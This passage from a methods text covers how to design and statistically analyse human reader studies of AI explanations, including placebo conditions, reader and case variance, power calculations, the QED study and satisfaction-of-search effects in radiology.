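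The way people read explanations also changes as they see more of them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences with words shaded in different strengths of red. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important a chosen word had been to the model. Although the shading was random and each worker saw the sentences in a different order, the ratings rose gradually over the session and had not levelled off by the end. In a second experiment, with 25 German speakers, the ratings levelled off about halfway through.

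Random shading contains no information about a model, so the workers weren't learning how one behaved. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people begin cautiously to leave room at the top of the scale, then adjust once they have seen the range of colours. They left out a training phase so that they could observe such changes. In a third experiment, with real heatmaps and 60 new people, there was no significant drift for the ordinary heatmaps, but each person saw only 50 sentences in that form. The effect may therefore be small in short studies. In a longer study, ten practice heatmaps may not be enough for readers to settle, and the later condition will have more settled readers.

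### Separating what readers learn from what they see

The most reliable remedy is to use separate readers for each condition, so that no explanation can influence the output-only group. Differences between people then no longer cancel out, so the study needs more readers. In an example by Hillis and Schartz, 20 readers in separate groups gave about the same chance of detecting a difference as eight in a fully crossed design. The extra readers are affordable when they are crowd workers. Colin and colleagues used 30 people per condition and estimate that testing another explanation method on one of their tasks costs about $50. When the readers are specialist doctors, doubling their number could make the study infeasible.

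When readers are scarce, a modified crossover can recover some of the lost efficiency. Half the readers see only outputs for the whole first session, while the other half see explanations throughout, and then they swap. The first session alone gives a clean comparison between separate groups, which the usual crossover lacks because each reader sees both conditions in the first session. The second session shows how well people do after the explanations are removed. Researchers should still recruit enough readers for the first session to give a useful answer by itself.

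Another option is to give each reader a different model in each condition. Half the readers see model A with explanations and model B without, and the other half see the reverse, so neither condition gets the easier model. What readers learn about one model is of little use for judging the other, although a reader who discovers that one relies on backgrounds will probably check the backgrounds in the other, particularly if both were trained on the same photographs. Readers also need new photographs for the second model, because they may remember which bird was in each of the earlier ones. Researchers still need several pairs of models to support a general claim.

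The third remedy is to measure learning itself. In a *teaching phase*, readers see the model's inputs and outputs, with or without explanations. In a *test phase*, everyone predicts the model's outputs on new inputs without explanations. Colin and colleagues used this design with separate groups and three rounds of teaching and testing. One of their models distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background. After the third round, people who had learned with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for people who had learned without explanations.

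Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment for always showing people the same inputs first without explanations and then with them. Their design avoids this, but it can't measure how much an explanation helps someone while they are making a decision. A heatmap that draws a doctor's attention to one suspicious spot may help her with that patient without teaching her any general rule about the model. In the gull example, a test phase would detect the 12 points that came from learning and miss the other 3. Studies should therefore keep the explanations on screen when they test decision support and remove them when they test whether people understand a model.

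### What the comparison group sees

Researchers can compare an explanation with several things, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Input alone against input with output | The effect of the model's output |
| Output alone against output with explanation | The effect of adding the explanation |
| Output with confidence against output with confidence and explanation | Whether the explanation adds anything to a simple number |
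| Output with placebo against output with explanation | The effect of what the explanation contains |

The second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation as a whole, including any effect of having more to look at, and the fourth isolates the effect of its content. The age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues included both comparisons. They randomly assigned people to conditions, and everyone who saw a guess saw one from the same model.

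| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 10.0 |
| Photograph and model's guess | 8.4 |
| The same, with a real heatmap | 8.0 |
| The same, with a heatmap from a flawed model | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random heatmap | 8.7 |

If the study had included only the first and third groups, it would have shown a gain of two years with the explained model, and readers of the paper might have attributed that gain to the heatmaps. But the guess alone accounts for 1.6 years of it. The differences among the last four groups were not statistically significant. The researchers had planned to detect differences of one year with about 83 people per group, so the remaining gain of 0.4 years could be real but too small to confirm. Another group, which saw the guess without a heatmap but was introduced to the AI as a teammate named Pat, also had an average error of 8.0 years.

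The confidence condition matters because many models already produce a confidence score. If people can tell that the model may be wrong as well from "gull, 54%" as from a heatmap, the heatmap isn't worth the time it takes to read. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested heatmaps alone, scores alone, both together, and neither. This design shows whether a heatmap still helps people who can see the scores.

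A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but has no useful content. It controls for the possibility that people look harder, or feel more confident, whenever a model's output comes with an apparent explanation. Researchers who study how people use computers have used placebos for longer, but seldom for comparison with a working system. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found 27 relevant publications, of which 11 compared a sham system with a baseline and only four compared a sham system with a working one.

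Researchers can make a placebo by borrowing an explanation from another case. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled their written explanations so that each forecast came with the explanation for a different week. Their language-model readers judged the size of the forecast's error correctly 45% of the time with no explanation, 48% with the real one and 46% with the borrowed one. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The researchers conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. That is plausible, but the rise with borrowed explanations narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

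Explanations borrowed from other cases have the right length and style, but readers may notice the mismatch. A heatmap from another photograph could highlight empty sky, and a written reason could mention a red beak on a bird whose beak is yellow. Borrowing only from cases with the same output makes the mismatch less obvious. Borrowed explanations also still come from the real model, so they can reveal its general patterns. If the heatmaps often highlight water, an attentive reader can notice this even after they are shuffled. Borrowed explanations therefore work better as placebos when readers judge individual outputs than when they learn to predict the model.

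For prediction tasks, a scrambled model is a better source of placebo explanations. Researchers can replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, generate explanations from this scrambled version and show them with the real model's outputs. Colin and colleagues used a simpler placebo, a map of the parts of each photograph that naturally catch the eye, which doesn't depend on the model. For written explanations, researchers can use empty statements. In the pension study, a real explanation might point out that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The placebo would only repeat that claiming at 70 pays the most.

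Shymanski and colleagues gave 63 people real explanations, 63 empty ones as placebos, and 63 no explanations, then tested everyone without explanations. The average errors were 2.52, 3.05 and 2.87 years, respectively. Real explanations clearly reduced error compared with placebos (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was less certain (p = 0.07), but it was significant when the researchers scored people by the bonuses they earned. People were equally satisfied with the assistant whether they got real explanations or placebos.

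A placebo that makes people's predictions worse can therefore make an explanation look more helpful than it is. In Colin and colleagues' hardest task, the model got half the images wrong. In the final round, people correctly predicted 59% of its outputs after learning without explanations, 49% after learning with placebos, and 58% on average after learning with one of the six real methods. The real heatmaps seem to have helped by about ten points over the placebo, even though they were no better than having no explanation. With about 30 people in each group, chance could explain much of the placebo's poor result.

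Shymanski and colleagues argue that random or misleading explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline and prefer empty ones. But an empty heatmap is hard to imagine, and a plainly uninformative sentence may not hold people's attention as long as a real explanation. With an output-only group, a study doesn't have to rely on a perfect placebo. If a real explanation beats the placebo but not the output alone, the result gives no reason to show it to users. If it beats the output alone but not the placebo, it may be worth showing, but the researchers can't attribute the benefit to the method that produced it.

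## How variation among readers and cases enters the result

If 20 readers judge the same 50 outputs, a study has 1,000 readings in each condition, but those readings aren't independent. A careless reader makes mistakes on many outputs, and a misleading output can fool most of the readers. An analysis that treats the readings as independent usually makes the result look more certain than it is.

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with an example about cat food. Each day for 28 days, a manufacturer gives one cat a recipe in the morning and another recipe in the evening. The average meal is 93 grams of the first recipe and 107 grams of the second. A standard test that treats the 56 meals as independent gives a p-value of 0.09, which is weak evidence of a preference. But only seven cats ate those meals. If two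 of them especially liked the second recipe, they raised its average every time they ate it, and seven other cats might show no preference.

Repeated measurements also help because some cats eat more of everything, and comparing each cat's own meals removes that difference in appetite. Both effects occur in a reader study, for cases as well as readers.

### A model of the readers' scores

Obuchowski and Rockette published one of the standard ways to account for all this in 1995. Their method starts from one score for each reader in each condition, such as an AUC or a sensitivity. Hillis and Schartz write the model as:

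score of reader j in condition i = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The overall average score |
| τᵢ | How much condition i raises or lowers scores on average |
| Rⱼ | How much better or worse reader j is than the average reader |
| (τR)ᵢⱼ | How much more or less condition i helps reader j than it helps the average reader |
| εᵢⱼ | Error from the particular cases in the study and from the reader's own inconsistency |

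The study is meant to estimate the difference between the two values of τ. The last three terms vary at random around zero. Var(TR) is the variance of the (τR) terms and equals half the variance, across readers, of the true difference between conditions. The T stands for "test", the radiologists' word for a condition. If Var(TR) is 0.0003, the true gains of the middle 95% of readers span about 0.10 on the AUC scale, for example from −0.02 to 0.08.

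The errors are related to each other because everyone judges the same cases. The model describes this with three covariances, which measure how far two errors tend to rise and fall together:

- Cov1 is for the same reader in different conditions. A reader who gets an easy set of cases will score well in both.
- Cov2 is for different readers in the same condition.
- Cov3 is for different readers in different conditions.

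Calculating the uncertainty of the difference between conditions starts with one reader's score in one condition minus her score in the other. Her general ability, R, cancels out, leaving two (τR) terms, which contribute 2Var(TR) to the variance, and two errors, which contribute 2[Var(error) − Cov1]. Subtracting Cov1 reflects the benefit of comparing a reader with herself.

Now add a second reader. The two readers' differences are related because they come from the same cases. Multiplying them out gives two pairs of errors from the same condition and two from different conditions, so their covariance is 2(Cov2 − Cov3). An average over J readers contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, all divided by J²:

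variance of the difference = (2/J) × [Var(TR) + Var(error) − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose that with 100 cases, Var(TR) is 0.0003, Var(error) is 0.0016, Cov1 and Cov2 are both 0.0006, and Cov3 is 0.0004. For six readers, the variance is (2/6) × [0.0003 + 0.0016 − 0.0006 + 5 × 0.0002], or about 0.00077, and the standard error is 0.028. If the number of cases doubles, Var(error) and the covariances halve, but Var(TR) stays the same.

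| Readers | Cases | Readings in total | Standard error | Standard error if readings were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 100 | 4,800 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 200 | 2,400 | 0.021 | 0.016 |

The last column leaves out Var(TR) and all the covariances, which makes the standard error with 24 readers appear about half its true size. An AUC gain of 0.03 would then appear to be 2.6 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would report as a clear success, when it is actually 1.4.

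### The limit that cases set

Quadrupling the number of readers improved precision slightly less than doubling the number of cases, although it took twice as many readings. As J grows, most of the formula shrinks towards zero, but one part does not:

smallest possible variance = 2(Cov2 − Cov3)

In the example, this is 0.0004, so the standard error can't fall below 0.020 with these 100 cases, no matter how many readers there are. With 200 cases, the limit is 0.014.

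Cov2 − Cov3 is large when an explanation helps all readers on some cases and misleads all of them on others. Suppose heatmaps mark the decisive detail in ten of 50 photographs of wrongly named birds. In another 50 such photographs, they might have marked it in three, or in 15. Adding readers gives a more precise estimate of how much these heatmaps help, but no information about the heatmaps for other photographs.

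The number of readers also limits precision. With six readers and unlimited cases, the variance would still be 2Var(TR)/6, which gives a standard error of 0.010. If the claim covers several models, the choice of models adds another source of variation.

It's hard to say how high the limit from cases would be in a typical study of explanations. In the invented example, Cov2 − Cov3 is 12.5% of Var(error). Hillis and Schartz report 13% for one radiology study, but between −2% and 1.4% for 20 others, all from only two original experiments. They expect a value near zero when the conditions are similar. Seeing an output with an explanation is similar to seeing it without one, which suggests a low limit. But if explanations are excellent for some outputs and misleading for others, the limit could be high. More published estimates would help, but researchers rarely report them, even in radiology.

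### Estimating the effect of the cases

Researchers can see directly from the readers' scores how much the gain varies from reader to reader. Variation among cases is harder to measure, because a fully crossed study has only one set of cases, and researchers have to estimate from it how much the scores would change with another set.

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz proposed using the *jackknife* in 1992. It leaves out one case at a time, recalculates each reader's AUC, and converts the result into a *pseudovalue*, which represents that case's contribution. For a study with c cases:

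pseudovalue = c × AUC with all cases − (c − 1) × AUC without this case

If a reader's AUC is 0.825 with all 100 cases and 0.820 without case 7, the pseudovalue of case 7 is 100 × 0.825 − 99 × 0.820, or 1.32. This is well above 0.825 because the reader judged that case well. Researchers then run an ordinary analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, treating both readers and cases as random samples. In a fully crossed study, this gives the same answer as the Obuchowski–Rockette method if both use the jackknife and calculate the AUC the same way.

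The *bootstrap* draws many new sets of cases from the original set, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The variation in scores across these sets provides estimates of the error variance and covariances for the Obuchowski–Rockette model. Some statisticians have proposed bootstrap methods that don't use the model. Hillis and Schartz write that researchers rarely use these methods, and they cite a discussion of the methods' bias.

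Gallas and colleagues avoid resampling by using an exact formula for the variance of the AUC. The formula applies because an AUC calculated by counting pairs is an average over all pairs of one faulty and one sound case, which makes it a *U-statistic*. The method makes it easy to plan a study whose share of faulty cases differs from the pilot's, such as a main study with 20% wrong outputs after a pilot with 50%. However, it works only for measures that are U-statistics, while the Obuchowski–Rockette method works for any measure of performance.

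### How many readers and cases a study needs

Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is as large as the one they want to detect. Hillis and Schartz demonstrate the calculation with data from Carolyn Van Dyke's comparison of two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging for finding tears in the wall of the aorta. Five radiologists read both kinds of scan for 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. Their average AUC was 0.941 with one kind and 0.897 with the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088, so the techniques could have been equally good or very different.

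For a new study to have 80% power to detect an AUC difference of 0.05, it would need these numbers:

| Readers | Cases | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | – |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

From five readers up, the total amount of reading hardly changes, so the best number of readers depends on whether readers or cases are harder to find. Three readers are too few because they give a poor estimate of how much readers differ. Even with unlimited cases, the observed difference in a three-reader study would have to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant, instead of the usual two or so, and power would level off at roughly 60%.

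A study needs fewer cases if its conclusion is narrower. With five readers, 126 cases are enough if the conclusion applies only to those five people (a "fixed readers" analysis), and 166 are enough if it applies only to the cases in the study ("fixed cases"). Treating readers as fixed makes sense for a hospital that wants to know whether heatmaps help its own five dermatologists. Treating cases as fixed is harder to justify in a study of explanations, because nobody needs help judging outputs that researchers have already checked. Hillis and Schartz complain that papers too often don't state which populations their conclusions cover.

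Researchers without pilot data can estimate the error variance for an AUC from a formula by Obuchowski:

Var(error) = (0.0099/n) × exp(−a²/2) × [5a² + 8 + (a² + 8)/k]

Here, n is the number of faulty cases, k is the number of sound cases for each faulty one, and a is √2 times the value below which a standard bell curve has an area equal to the AUC. For 50 faulty and 50 sound cases, the formula gives about 0.0016 if the AUC is 0.88 and 0.0027 if it is 0.75. Difficult tasks, which often include spotting a good model's errors, therefore need more cases. For Van Dyke's study, the formula gave a value 36% higher than the one Hillis and Schartz estimated from the data, so in that example it would have tended to make the study larger than necessary.

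These calculations are for a fully crossed design. Separate groups of readers, which are often better for testing explanations, need more reading as well as more people. In the Van Dyke example, two groups of ten need 2,700 readings, compared with 2,144 for the eight crossed readers in the table. With J readers in each group, the formula becomes:

variance of the difference = (2/J) × [Var(R) + Var(TR) + Var(error) − Cov3 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

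Var(R) no longer cancels out, and Cov3 replaces the larger Cov1. If Var(R) is 0.0010 in the invented example, each group needs 12 readers to match the standard error of six readers in the crossed design. The study then requires four times as many people and twice as many readings.

Crowd workers may also vary more than people who come to a laboratory. Bürki and Vasishth (2024), in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study*, compared 45 people who named pictures in a laboratory with 45 who did so online, and concluded that the sample sizes needed online were a real drawback. They point out that every design suffers if people are less consistent from one trial to the next, while only comparisons between groups suffer if people differ more in their average performance.

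Variation among cases limits both designs equally. A team that recruits 1,000 crowd workers to judge 20 outputs has dealt with variation among readers but still has only 20 cases to generalize from.

### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this since at least 1964, when Coleman raised the issue for experiments with words. Clark made the argument famous in 1973, when psychologists allowed for differences between people but treated the words in an experiment as the only words of interest. If people recognised 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the result might hold for other people but not for other nouns and verbs. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect. Tests that ignored variation in either people or words could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

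If an analysis ignores variation among cases, recruiting more people makes a false positive more likely. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, imagine many laboratories that each show people a selection of landscapes and houses and time how quickly they respond to the landscapes. Each laboratory then compares response times for images whose file sizes are odd and even numbers of bytes. This difference is irrelevant to the task, but in any small selection, one group of images will be slightly easier by chance. With enough participants, almost every laboratory that ignored variation among images would find a significant difference. Half would conclude that people respond faster to even-sized images, and the other half that they respond faster to odd-sized ones.

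A study that shows explanations with one set of outputs and omits them for another set could make this mistake. Using the same outputs in both conditions cancels differences in their difficulty but not in the quality of their explanations, so a fully crossed study is still limited by its cases.

The argument reached social psychology much later, largely through *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Judd, Westfall and Kenny. The paper recommends *mixed-effects models*, which analyse individual answers instead of one score per reader and estimate variation among people and among stimuli at the same time. These models differ from radiology's methods but address the same sources of variation.

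Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, calculate how the number of stimuli limits power. Suppose each person sees different stimuli in each condition, the true effect is half a standard deviation, and the stimuli and their interaction with the condition account for 30% of all variation. By their formula, power cannot exceed about 20% with eight stimuli or about 70% with 32, however many people take part. They cite a research area in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

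Giving each person different cases greatly increases the number of cases in a study without giving anyone more to judge. If 30 people judge 15 cases each, a crossed study uses 15 cases in total, while a study with new cases for each person uses 450. Judd and colleagues prove that the second design is always more powerful than the crossed one when the number of answers per person is the same. Where 450 cases are too many, they suggest three groups of ten people, each group with its own 15 cases, for a total of 45.

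### Human ratings of language systems

Researchers who build language systems often ask people to rate the output, and their studies are usually small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons of a new system with the best existing one, from 41 papers at a leading conference in 2019. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common number of ratings per item was three. About a third of the experiments did not report how many ratings each item received, and 28% did not report the total number of workers.

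Card and colleagues estimated how much ratings vary in several large datasets, then simulated thousands of experiments to find out what such studies can detect. In the simulations, workers and items varied both in their average ratings and in how their ratings differed between systems. With the variation typical of most of the datasets, a study with three workers and 100 items had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with little variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

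Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. In an example from the same paper, 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A study with 100 participants has more than 80% power to detect this preference, while one with 25 has about 30%. With 25 participants, a preference for B is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) share it, so every study of that size that finds a significant preference for B overstates it. If researchers publish only significant results, the literature could make an explanation method look much better than it is.

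Later work suggests that these requirements may have been too low. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that every measure it tested needed many raters and many items. The best balance between the two depended on the measure. For example, when the score was the share of items on which one system beat the other, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

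*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated the same people rating many items, instead of drawing the ratings for each item separately. This raised p-values and the number of raters needed. For one measure, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 in a dataset on chatbot conversation safety. In a dataset of toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches.

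Similar ideas have spread to tests that need no human raters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a language-model test as a sample from a larger population, and gives a formula for the smallest difference between two models that a test of a given length can detect. Reporting has also improved in places. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study in which five experts judged whether rewritten legal sentences keep their meaning, completed a datasheet that asks for statistical power and reported 0.33 for the comparison of its two best automatic measures. That is less than half the usual target, so readers can tell that a finding of no difference would have been weak evidence that the two measures perform equally well.

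### A large study with 100 questions

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the larger experiments on whether explanations help people spot wrong outputs. The experiment avoided many of the usual weaknesses, so it illustrates well how case variation can still cause problems.

QED is a format for explaining answers that a system finds in a passage of text. Suppose the question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, and the answer is Hayao Miyazaki. The explanation marks the sentence that contains the answer and links "the film howl's moving castle" in the question to the film's title in that sentence. Readers can check whether the sentence is about the film and answers the question. They might notice that the passage also names the author of the original novel.

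The researchers selected 100 questions, each with a passage and a proposed answer. Fifty answers were wrong guesses by a real model. The other 50 were right answers that the model did not give because its confidence was too low. The researchers chose these to make the task harder. They created the explanations by hand to imitate a model that reasons in the QED format. The study therefore tested the format under favourable conditions, and its result doesn't show that explanations generated by a real model would help.

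One study divided 354 native English speakers in the United States into three groups and told all of them that the system was wrong about half the time. Each person judged about 40 answers, giving 14,115 judgments in total.

| What readers saw | Readers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, passage and answer | 121 | 90.4% | about 45% | 67.5% |
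| The same, with the key sentence highlighted | 117 | 92.4% | 47.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, with a full QED explanation | 116 | 90.6% | 49.7% | 70.2% |

With QED explanations, people caught about five more wrong answers in every 100, but they still missed half. The full explanation helped only slightly more than a highlighted sentence, which is much easier to produce.

Lamm and colleagues analyzed the 14,115 judgments with a mixed-effects model rather than treating them as independent. The model estimates the *log-odds* of a correct judgment, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being correct to the chance of being wrong. On wrong answers, QED explanations raised the log-odds by 0.25 (standard deviation 0.11, reported p-value 0.015). For a typical reader and question, this raises the chance of a correct judgment from about 42% to 48%. Highlighting the sentence raised the log-odds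 by 0.15, also with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the difference between the two kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance.

They also report that QED explanations significantly lowered accuracy on right answers, but the table shows no drop (90.4% without explanations and 90.6% with them). The reported effect probably measures how much less the explanations helped with right answers than with wrong ones.

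The model includes a separate adjustment, called a *random intercept*, for each reader and each question. The adjustments had a standard deviation of 0.63 for readers and 0.90 for questions. Without an explanation, a typical reader would catch the error in about 64% of cases for a question one standard deviation easier than average, and 23% for a question one standard deviation harder. This gap was several times larger than the effect of the explanations.

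Random intercepts account for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for differences in how much the explanation helps. That would require a *random slope*, which gives each question its own explanation effect. The effects probably did differ, since a QED explanation could immediately show that an answer is about the wrong film but be useless when the mistake is a subtle difference between two verbs.

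Without the slope, the model assumes that the explanation changes the log-odds by the same amount for all 50 wrong answers. If the effect really varies from question to question with a standard deviation of s, the missing variance is s²/50. Lamm and colleagues don't report s, but we can see what different values would do to their main result:

| Variation in the effect between questions (s) | Standard error of the average effect | Effect of 0.25 in standard errors |
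|---|---|---|
| 0, as the model assumes | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| 0.9, the same as the variation in difficulty | 0.17 | 1.5 |

The result is significant in the first row but not in the other two, by the usual threshold of about two standard errors. Recruiting ten times as many readers would reduce the standard error in the last row only from 0.17 to about 0.13. Spreading the same 14,115 judgments over twice as many questions would reduce it to 0.14. Each question received about 47 judgments in each condition, which is enough to estimate how the effect varied across questions, and that estimate could indicate which row is closest to the truth.

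Readers probably also differed in how much the explanations helped them. This matters less because each person was in only one group. Some people in the QED group may have done well because they were good at the task, and others because the explanations suited them, but the model accounts for both as differences between readers.

Its treatment of lenient readers is a bigger problem. A reader who accepts almost everything does well on right answers and badly on wrong ones, and a single adjustment for overall accuracy can't represent that. The study probably underestimates how much readers varied on the wrong answers, which matter most. In simulations of a somewhat more complicated design, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* found that models with only random intercepts had false positive rates of up to 20%, compared with about 6% for models with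 all the relevant slopes.

False positives can be even more common when everyone takes part in both conditions. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments in which every person saw every item in both conditions and the true average effect was zero. Models with only random intercepts gave a significant result 40% to 50% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The false-positive rate for QED should be lower, because its readers were in separate groups and only the questions appeared in every condition. Frossard and Renaud describe a study of women's makeup and hormone levels that its authors retracted solely because they had used only random intercepts. A fuller model seriously weakened the main result.

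Barr and colleagues recommend including every slope that the design allows, and in their simulations this lost little power even when no slopes were needed. Other statisticians object that it can waste power. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, cites evidence that the loss can be considerable when the effect hardly varies between people or items, and notes that very complex models may fail to produce an answer. Frossard and Renaud also found unreliable results from models that were too simple or too complex.

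A study of explanations usually compares only two or three conditions, so it can avoid most of this complexity. Researchers should let the explanation's effect vary between cases, and also between readers if each reader judges cases both with and without the explanation. If the statistical model fails to converge, they can drop the correlations between slopes and intercepts. Doing so made little difference to the false-positive rate in simulations by Barr and colleagues. Researchers should settle these rules before collecting data, because otherwise they could pick the statistical model that makes the explanation look best.

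## Missing a second fault after finding the first

A case can have more than one thing wrong with it. An AI-written answer may contain two false sentences, and a model that relies on rulers to recognise melanoma may also rely on the dark corners that some cameras leave in photographs. When sensitivity is calculated, a faulty case counts as caught once the reader flags it, so the result doesn't show whether she found both problems. An explanation that draws her attention to one problem could keep her from looking for the other.

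Radiologists call the equivalent mistake *satisfaction of search*, when a reader misses an abnormality because she has already found another. Tuddenham described it in 1962 and Smith in 1967. They thought that a radiologist searches an image for its meaning, feels satisfied once she finds an abnormality that explains it, and stops too soon. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), reports that nobody tested this for about 30 years and attributes up to a third of certain radiological reading errors to the effect. Psychologists now prefer the name "subsequent search misses" because it doesn't assume a cause.

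### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

Comparing patients who have two abnormalities with patients who have one isn't enough. If readers miss more fractures in people with several injuries, the reason may be that those fractures are harder to see.

Kevin Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa avoided this problem in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990). They took images with real abnormalities, which they called native, and added a simulated lung nodule to a copy of each. The nodule never overlapped the native abnormality, which was physically identical in both versions. Readers judged both versions, and the researchers analysed only the responses about the native abnormality. The average AUC for native abnormalities was significantly lower when the nodule was present.

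In later experiments with this design that used film, readers found fewer native abnormalities and raised about as many false alarms as before, so they had become worse at telling abnormal from normal. In newer studies of digital X-rays, such as *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015), in which 20 radiologists read 64 images twice, the nodule mainly made readers more reluctant to report anything else. Adamo and colleagues say the reason for the change is unclear. Both patterns are bad for the patient, but an instruction to report doubtful findings might help readers who are merely reluctant but not those who can no longer recognise the abnormalities.

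The paired design scores the native abnormality whether or not the reader found the nodule first, so a drop in that score could come from the nodule's presence in the image rather than its discovery. To separate the two, researchers have to account for the order of discovery, which is easy to get wrong.

### Three possible causes

The oldest explanation is that readers stop searching too soon after finding the first fault, and for a long time the evidence seemed to be against it. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991), a typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. Readers found the added nodules after 18 seconds on average and the abnormalities already in the images after 25. They spent the same total time on images with no lesions, one or two.

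But total time includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the nodule. If that takes ten seconds and she finishes at the usual time, she has searched the rest of the image for ten seconds less. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment with chest CT scans that supports this. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, with no significant difference in total time. Most of those readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists may behave differently.

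Eye-tracking results are harder to reconcile with early stopping. A reader who stops too soon should miss things she never looked at, but in one study of chest X-rays that Adamo and colleagues describe, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998) recorded the gaze of 20 radiologists on ten X-rays, each shown with and without a nodule. The radiologists looked at the native abnormalities for just as long when the nodule was there. In contrast, when psychologists had people search for the letter T among shapes like an L, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, which may be why they rarely overlook a whole region.

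Readers can look at an abnormality without recognising it. Researchers usually infer why a reader missed one from how long the reader's eyes stayed on the spot. They count a brief look as a failure to recognise the abnormality and a long one as a decision to dismiss it. Using a single cut-off for all abnormalities is crude, so Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, had 20 readers say aloud what they were attending to in 58 X-rays. The readers' comments pointed more towards failures of recognition than their gaze times had. However, talking also reduced the satisfaction of search effect, so these readers may not have been searching normally.

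Another explanation is that finding one target biases people towards similar ones. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people were less likely to miss a second item that matched the first in colour or category, and they did best when the two were identical. They still missed some identical items, so this bias can't explain every miss.

The evidence from medical images is mixed. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023), 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students looked for masses and calcium deposits in computer-generated mammograms. After finding one lesion, the students found 37% of second lesions of the same kind and 19% of second lesions of the other kind. The experienced readers found about 30% of each. Both groups found a second lesion faster when it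 was the same kind as the first. But the experienced readers did no better than the students overall, and both groups often clicked on healthy tissue, so the task may not have drawn much on radiologists' knowledge.

People can miss something large when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a well-known experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. They were looking for nodules from the start, so the result is weak evidence about how finding a nodule affects what else they notice.

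The remaining explanation is that the first target uses up attention or memory that the reader needs for the second. People in psychology experiments miss fewer second targets if the first one disappears from the screen once they have found it. Clutter around a target makes people more likely to miss it if they have just found another, but has little effect if it is the only target. People are also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes land on it 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. This resembles the *attentional blink*, a brief lapse after someone recognizes any target in a rapid sequence.

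Adamo and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain why a target should keep using up attention after someone has found it. They propose that the target stays in working memory as a template for the rest of the search, taking up capacity and favouring similar targets until the template fades. The idea fits most of the findings, but they describe it as largely untested.

### Ghosts in the forest

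Hollingworth and colleagues designed an experiment to test early stopping more fairly. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Some faces were easy to spot and others blended into the background. Each scene had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, and each person saw only one version of each scene. Sixty people without medical training had 30 minutes for 60 scenes. They clicked on every face they found and decided when to end each search.

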